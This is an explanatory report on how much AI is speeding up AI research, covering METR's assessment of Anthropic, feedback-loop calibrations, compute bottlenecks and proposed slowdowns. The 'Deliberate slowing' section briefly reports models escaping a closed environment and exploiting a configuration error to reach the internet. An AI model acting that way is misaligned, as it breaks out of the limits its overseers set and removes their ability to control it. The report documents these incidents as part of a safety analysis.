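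Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is most useful for showing which measurements would change the answer.

### Naam's larger gap

Naam wrote in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, less than a doubling would be enough.

Much of that difference could come from how one measures AI's contribution to research. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of their own productivity, while Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, looks at the work's output. Token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens alone explained the increase in experiments, doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousandfold increase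 in tokens.

Kwa (2026), who helped develop METR's time horizons, gives a third figure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree.

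The next table puts each figure into Cunningham and colleagues' calibration and leaves everything else the same.

| Measure of AI's contribution | Gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity reported by Anthropic staff | 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |
| Kwa's lower bound for researchers | 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times |
| Experiments per researcher at OpenAI | 1.6 times | 3% | 5.2 times |

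The last row reaches the lower end of Naam's range. Naam did not make this calculation himself, and the figures come from different companies and periods, but it shows that a single input can account for a gap of this size. Self-reports probably overstate AI's contribution. Counting experiments probably understates it, since researchers may be running larger or better-chosen experiments.

Naam also doubts that adding AI researchers helps as much as some models assume. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour speeds up software improvement about 2.6-fold. That assumption is unusually favourable, since economists normally expect doubling staff to at most double output.

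Naam reviews experiments with groups of AI agents that suggest much weaker returns on hard problems. In many of them, each tenfold increase in the number of agents improves the result by the same fixed amount or less. If each doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last, a workforce with these returns would soon be unable to supply it. But most of these experiments test how well a group solves a set problem, whereas AI research can often be divided into many separate projects. Naam calls his calibration tentative and wants to revise it as data arrive.

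Smith sets Naam's case beside an opposing one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where answers can be checked and AI systems went from poor to outstanding within a few years. An automated researcher that worked ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do about 50 times as much work in a week. Both could be right, because Patel describes what would happen once AI matched the best human researchers, while Naam's ratio describes the current loop. Patel's argument is weaker on how much progress the extra work would produce, and Naam expects those returns to fall.

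### The input that newer evidence would change

Both calibrations predate METR's report of 5 November 2026 on research at Anthropic, in which METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

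If METR is right, the figure to revise is the 9% increase in research effort per ECI point. At the 15% threshold, research effort would grow about 12-fold over 16 points. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model happened to tell METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That doesn't put Anthropic at the threshold, because the internal model is probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one person's productivity is not the same as a company's research effort. A few months earlier, the same staff had reported about half as large a gain with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the threshold if the internal model were less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5.

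Some sceptics would change a different input, the growth of research effort. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports their view that Anthropic's gains reflect spending on compute that is growing even faster than capability. If research effort grew sixfold a year while efficiency only tripled, the returns would fall to about 0.6 and the threshold would rise to 25%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this objection, because research effort also includes compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Robin Hanson writes in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026) that others see a one-time jump or think benchmark scores no longer measure real ability.

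METR did not find strong diminishing returns or serious bottlenecks, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't check whether returns have held up as effort grew. That would require figures AI companies have not published: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, how research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

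## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's best guesses imply that, by October 2026, AI was making Anthropic's models improve about 60% faster than they would have without it. These guesses come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's unpublished data about its research and development (R&D). They are very uncertain, and the public can't see most of the evidence.

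### What METR could see

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The data METR received, according to its summary reproduced by Mowshowitz, included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents over time. Outsiders would need several of these to estimate the returns to research. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the company's acceleration met METR often and did some of the analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason.

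In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

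Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. Even with full access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

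| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

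The 95% interval accounts for scatter in the scores under one method of analysis. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, which shows how much the answer depends on the method. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The lower figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic sped up more than its competitors, or that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period.

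METR raised that second possibility itself, as Infobae notes. If Anthropic's normal rate of progress was 20% higher than its measured rate before October 2025, the speed-up would be 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6. METR also warned that the gains may be limited to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

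The result depends heavily on the unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Without them, the scores could still reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's analysis supported that explanation, because the smaller Claude Opus 4.7 fell on the trend from before Mythos. The newer internal models make a single jump less plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can run them to check.

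### How much of the increase came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute grew, but growth at a constant rate would not explain an acceleration.

METR also considered a burst of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that these could have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI.

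The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, not its share of all progress. If the old rate is 1, the new rate of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so the rate without AI would have been 1.18. The new rate is about 1.6 times that, which gives the 60% at the start of this section.

The same calculation gives 1.3 if the overall speed-up was 1.4, and 2.1 if it was 2.8. It also gives 1.3 if the speed-up was 1.9 but AI caused only half of it. METR's reasons for choosing 80% are mostly in the part that Anthropic removed, so outsiders have little basis for preferring 80% to a somewhat lower share.

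### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development. Whether the speed-up is nearer 1.6 or 2 therefore affects how soon these safeguards are due.

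In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it was small, its questions were too coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much research could accelerate at an early stage.

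The public version of Anthropic's next report, in August, described AI's effect on its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

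METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought that those models could plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic's private estimate of the acceleration was close enough to 2 that a small change in method could have put it above or below that number.

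Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the October assessment that Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold. That conclusion depends on whether the threshold applies to total acceleration or only to AI's contribution. Total acceleration was 1.9, which is nearly 2. AI's contribution was about 1.6 on METR's central figures, which falls short of the threshold, though the upper end of METR's interval does not.

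McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Later that month the company determined that it had met the threshold, but it based this on models it expected to have, not on those it had observed. Using a forecast is sensible for an early warning, but it adds little to the evidence that AI had already doubled the pace.

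### Why workers gain more than their company does

In informal polls in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, much larger than the gain METR measured for the company as a whole. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

A researcher might spend 20 hours a week writing code, 10 planning and discussing experiments, and 10 studying the results. An AI that makes coding ten times as fast would cut the coding to 2 hours and the whole week's work from 40 hours to 22, making the researcher about 1.8 times as productive. Someone thinking mainly of the coding might report being ten times as productive.

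The company gains less still, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose that human work accounts for a third of research effort, as in the earlier example based on salaries, and that the amount of computing power does not change. If a 1% gain in workers' productivity always raises research effort by a third of a per cent, then

company's uplift = (worker's uplift)^(1/3)

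| Worker's uplift | Company's uplift |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.3 times |

On this formula, workers would have to become eight times as productive for the company's research effort to double. For AI to multiply research effort by 1.6, as estimated, it would have to make workers about four times as productive, which is a third of the uplift that staff reported. The formula probably overstates the effect of very large gains, because at some point faster researchers would mostly be waiting for experiments to finish. But it also leaves out other ways AI may help, such as making experiments cheaper to run.

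Anthropic's figures from February 2026 show a similar gap. Staff who used Claude Opus 4.6 estimated their productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In the same month the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were speeding up the whole process by perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Under the formula, doubling output per worker would give the company a 26% gain, slightly more than Amodei's guess.

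Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but its survey did not define productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. The author would expect much faster AI progress if that were true. The reported gain could also mean only that respondents finished a few coding tasks in a quarter of the time.

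### Shares of code and research

Companies also publish figures on how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is a large change in how people work, but we can't infer a speed-up from it. AI's share would reach 80% if total output stayed the same and AI replaced most of the code people used to write, or if people wrote as much as before and AI added four times that amount. In the second case, the benefit depends on whether anyone needed the extra code.

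Earlier figures measured how much work people could delegate completely. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is broader. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. If people no longer had to spend any time on that 26% and the rest took as long as before, they could do at most 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). The gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead. It could also be smaller, because supervision takes time and the work that AI leads may be less valuable. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is another reason for caution.

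OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A system that needs this much help can still save time, but we cannot tell from the announcement how much faster OpenAI's research is going. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

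### Controlled trials

A controlled trial avoids relying on self-reports by comparing similar work done with and without AI. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. METR then randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, most of the programmers chose a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

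Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. They had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the models have improved so much since the trial. The mistaken self-reports are more relevant. People who had just done the work still got the direction of the effect wrong, which makes it hard to take a reported twelvefold gain at face value. But we can't use the trial to correct newer reports, since people may judge a large speedup more accurately than a small slowdown.

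METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. By then AI use had become so common that the design no longer worked well. METR (2026) found that the programmers and tasks left out of the trial could have much higher speed-ups than those in it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the programmer leaves the first group out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, the trial will show no speed-up. METR called these selection effects severe and began redesigning the study.

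Tests of AI agents working alone measure how much research AI can do without people, not how much it speeds up researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

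Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous work. The outcome for the two papers fits that account, though two is a very small sample. AI can save researchers weeks of programming without producing a good paper by itself. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

### What follows from a doubling

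Progress can continue at double its old pace without accelerating further. If Anthropic stays at 1.9 times its old rate, the two years from October 2026 will bring as much progress as 3.8 years did before. If the pace instead rises another 1.9-fold each year, it will reach 3.6 times the old rate in the first year and 6.9 times in the second, for a total of about 10.5 years' progress. METR compared only two average rates, which isn't enough to determine which path is more likely.

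According to METR, AI's part in the acceleration grew over the year, while other causes became less important. Suppose that in late 2025 AI added 0.3 to the old rate of 1 and other causes added 0.6. By October 2026, on METR's central figures, AI was adding 0.72 and other causes 0.18. The total is 1.9 both times, so the pace would have looked constant even though AI's contribution had more than doubled. If AI's contribution grew by another 0.42 over the next year and the other causes disappeared, the pace would rise to about 2.1, which is far less than another doubling.

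The starting figures in that example are invented, because METR did not publish a breakdown for late 2025. The example shows why AI's growing share is evidence for continued acceleration, but also why a doubling of the pace last year does not mean it will double again this year.

METR saw no serious bottlenecks for the next 12 months, so it concluded that even faster acceleration was a significant risk. But it was not confident in its assessment of the bottlenecks, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

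Mowshowitz is much more alarmed. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that events are running several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Rodriguez worries that each new model will arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next one.

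Todd's extrapolation starts from a rise of about 25 percentage points in six months. The tasks automated first were presumably the easiest, so the remaining ones could take much longer. Even full automation would not guarantee acceleration.

A sceptic can accept METR's measurements and still expect much less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The central estimate of 1.9 is well above that range, but if the figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, AI's contribution was about 1.3 and his forecast was roughly right. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the result.

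How long the acceleration lasts may depend on the kind of task. The AECI measures work with clear answers, where AI has improved most and can most easily take over from people. As it does so, more of the work left for people will be tasks such as choosing a question or judging whether a result is convincing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but did not produce results that the researchers would accept. The pace could keep rising if AI improves at that kind of judgement as quickly as it has at coding, but otherwise faster coding will help less and less.

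## Can computing power, human work and time keep up?

If AI makes 70% of research work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes 2.7 times as fast. A project that took 100 days would take 37, with 30 days for the work AI can't speed up and 7 for the work it can. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 30 days, so it could never go more than 3.3 times as fast.

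If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does it 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

In the 70% case, making the AI another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 2.7 to 3.3. Extending the original AI to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.3. A forecast of very fast research therefore depends more on how much of the work AI can do than on how fast AI does it.

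At an AI company, the slow part could be experiments that need scarce chips, decisions that people still make, or waiting for a training run to finish. METR saw no serious bottleneck at Anthropic for the 12 months after October 2026, but many forecasts look further ahead.

### When labour can replace experiments

The 70% example assumes that the slow part stays the same size. With much more help from AI, researchers might choose their experiments better and need fewer of them. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

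F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is research effort, K is the computing power available for research, L is human and AI labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. Compute and labour replace each other easily when σ is above 1 and poorly when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

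With γ at 0.3, σ at 0.5 and K fixed at 1, F equals 1/(0.3 + 0.7/L), the formula from the 70% example. The next table shows the factor by which research effort grows as labour increases and compute stays fixed. The weight on compute is 0.3 except in the last column, where it is two-thirds, compute's share of the budget if salaries take the other third.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, compute weighted two-thirds |
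|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 19 | about 51,000 | 38 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 25 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 6.3 | 53 | no limit | no limit |

Whenever σ is below 1 there is a ceiling, but it can be so high that it hardly matters. When σ is 0.9, the ceiling is 38 or 51,000, depending on the weight given to compute, and a tenfold increase in labour gives almost the same result as it would with no ceiling.

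Whitfill and Wu work out when progress would still accelerate without limit if AI could do everything a human researcher does but the amount of hardware stayed fixed. As before, λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is Ord's condition for full automation. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × λ must exceed β. If compute's weight, γ, is two-thirds, λ must then be more than three times β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as the technology advances. Human researchers alone could then set off an acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

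These conditions concern acceleration that never ends. With a ceiling of 38, research effort could still double five times before it levelled off.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption, they could infer how easily one replaces the other from how the mix changed with prices.

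Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, yet the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which implies that they were substituting it for human work. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is 2.58, well above 1.

The second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if nothing could replace them. This time the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

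Both versions describe the same spending, but they differ because one measures it in units of computation, whose price fell, and the other in large experiments, whose price rose.

The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, whatever they cost. If a company appears to keep buying the same amount of something as its price soars, that thing will look irreplaceable. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

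The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 falls below the threshold. The data also come from a period when compute and staff both grew, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if labour increased a hundredfold with the same chips.

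### Does progress need frontier-sized experiments?

Davidson has argued that a shortage of compute need not prevent an acceleration driven by software alone. The main reason to agree with him is that more thinking can reduce the compute that research needs. Whitfill and Wu explain that more labour could produce better ideas, more careful experimental designs and small tests that make large ones more informative. If results from models a thousandth of the size carried over reliably to full-size models, a company could run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-size experiment.

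That would be a large but one-time gain. In their model, the ability to learn from smaller experiments changes the long-run condition only if it keeps improving. Better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments either, because they raise the productivity of the same chips equally in experiments and in the frontier model.

Some discoveries also show their value only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers grows with training compute, so a test on very small models would have understated it. An automated researcher could face the same problem with a new design, however well it reasoned about the results of small tests.

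The history offers Davidson some support. If research compute stayed at about a third of training compute, companies could run no more near-frontier experiments in 2024 than a decade earlier, yet algorithms improved rapidly throughout. Fast progress is therefore possible with a fixed number of large experiments, at least while total compute and the number of researchers are growing. Whether progress can also accelerate depends on how much more researchers can learn from each experiment. That probably varies by task, since a company can test a faster version of existing code with little compute but may need a large training run to test a new kind of model.

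Experiments also compete for chips with the AI systems doing research. Cunningham and colleagues list the computing power for running AI as a separate possible bottleneck, because a more capable model speeds up research only if the company can afford to run enough copies of it. Tadepalli's model, in which both conditions for acceleration held in 49% of simulations, covers this use of chips. Tadepalli says it does not describe when a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an acceleration. The 49% is therefore probably too high if those shortages matter.

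### Growth in compute, power and money

AI companies have not yet had to manage with a fixed supply of chips. In early 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. The estimate for 2022 to 2024 was much less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year, because most figures for recent models are informal estimates.

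Much of the past gain in capability would have taken longer without the growth in physical compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, released about four years earlier. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they account for a factor of about 80, and physical compute for the remaining factor of at least a thousand. At that rate, better algorithms alone would have taken more than ten years to produce even the 100,000-fold increase.

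The same calculation works for recent progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency grows threefold, and both contribute in the same way, compute accounts for about 8 of the index's 14 points a year. If compute growth slowed to a doubling each year, the index would rise by fewer than 10 points a year, and efficiency would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to restore the old pace. AI could therefore speed up efficiency growth by that much without making the index rise any faster than it does now. The loss would probably be larger, because less compute also means fewer experiments.

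Physical limits make a slowdown certain at some point. Suppose AI uses 1% of a country's electricity and chips do 40% more work per watt each year. If AI's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as that of all AI chips combined does, its electricity use will grow about 2.4-fold a year and reach the country's whole supply in a little over five years.

Spending growth has a similar limit. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021, spending must grow about 2.5-fold a year to keep the stock of chips growing 3.3-fold. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market flotation on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Annual spending that started at that amount and grew 2.5-fold a year would pass $3 trillion after four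 years, roughly a tenth of US economic output. Revenue from better AI could pay for part of this through the economic loops, but Cunningham and colleagues think power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to constrain compute.

Some evidence also supports several more years of rapid growth. In 2024, Epoch AI examined power, chip production, data and communication delays between chips, and concluded that training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. That would mean growth of about 3.7-fold a year from GPT-4's release, a little below the historical rate. Epoch's conclusion is about what companies could build, and they would still have to find it worth the money.

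A single loss of compute does less damage than a lower growth rate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability needs a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind less than one might expect. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, losing half of it sets a company back about five and a half months, while slower growth sets it back further every year it lasts.

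### Human judgement and waiting

Human labour could remain a bottleneck if AI lacks what Cunningham and colleagues call "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. It could also remain one if people have to check AI's work. A researcher who can properly examine two results a day gains little from agents that produce twenty. A company could hire more people to check, but it can't increase its staff tenfold every time the agents improve. It could also let AI do the checking, or accept results that nobody has examined closely.

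Human judgement limits the pace of progress only as long as people choose to wait for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about society at large by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, but the people resolving it would think no faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decisions to get worse when technology speeds up and human thinking does not.

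Some institutions do impose delays on everyone. The US drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, and in 2020 the meeting on the first COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research faces few such legal delays, but training runs take time.

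Suppose a company spends three months on research for each new model and then three months training it. If the research goes ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 3.3, so the company produces new models only 1.8 times as often. But the company can partly choose how long to train. If algorithms become three times as efficient, it can train an equally good model in one month or spend three months on a better one. It can also keep improving its existing models and the software around them while the new one trains. Training time therefore limits how often a company can make large improvements more than it limits progress in between.

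### Deliberate slowing

A forecast that leaves out political and commercial decisions assumes that companies will go as fast as they can, but OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment.

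The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. At 14 ECI points a year, 11 days of progress amount to about 0.4 points, too little to show up in any public measurement.

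In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he called for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI's role in building its successors, and he announced steps that Anthropic would take by itself.

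Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions). WPXI adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei's proposed law would make every frontier company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency extend the wait.

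A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. In a 60-day wait, the company does 60 days of work at the old pace instead of the equivalent of 75, and it can make up the difference in 12 days once the wait is over. If the new model would double the pace, the same wait delays progress by 30 days. Waiting periods therefore slow progress most when each model speeds up research a great deal, which is when Amodei most wants it slowed. Every new model has its own wait, so the delays add up.

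The AI Futures Project has put these measures into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

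The figures assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress, and that the longer one applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Delaying pretraining by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. They note that this is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

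These results come from a model that already assumes strong feedback, and its medians summarise very wide ranges, so the results are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. The ranking makes sense, since a wait, unlike a postponed training run, acts directly on the feedback loop.

Outsiders can also do little to check whether a company keeps its promises. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The postponement is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But that earlier disclosure also means the delay was not a new concession on 30 November.

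Competition could shorten any slowdown, although perhaps less than many people expect. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too. Lifland is less optimistic about America slowing down alone. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. A slowdown that long would change a forecast much more than any of the pauses of 2026.

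## Will there be enough data and usable training signals?

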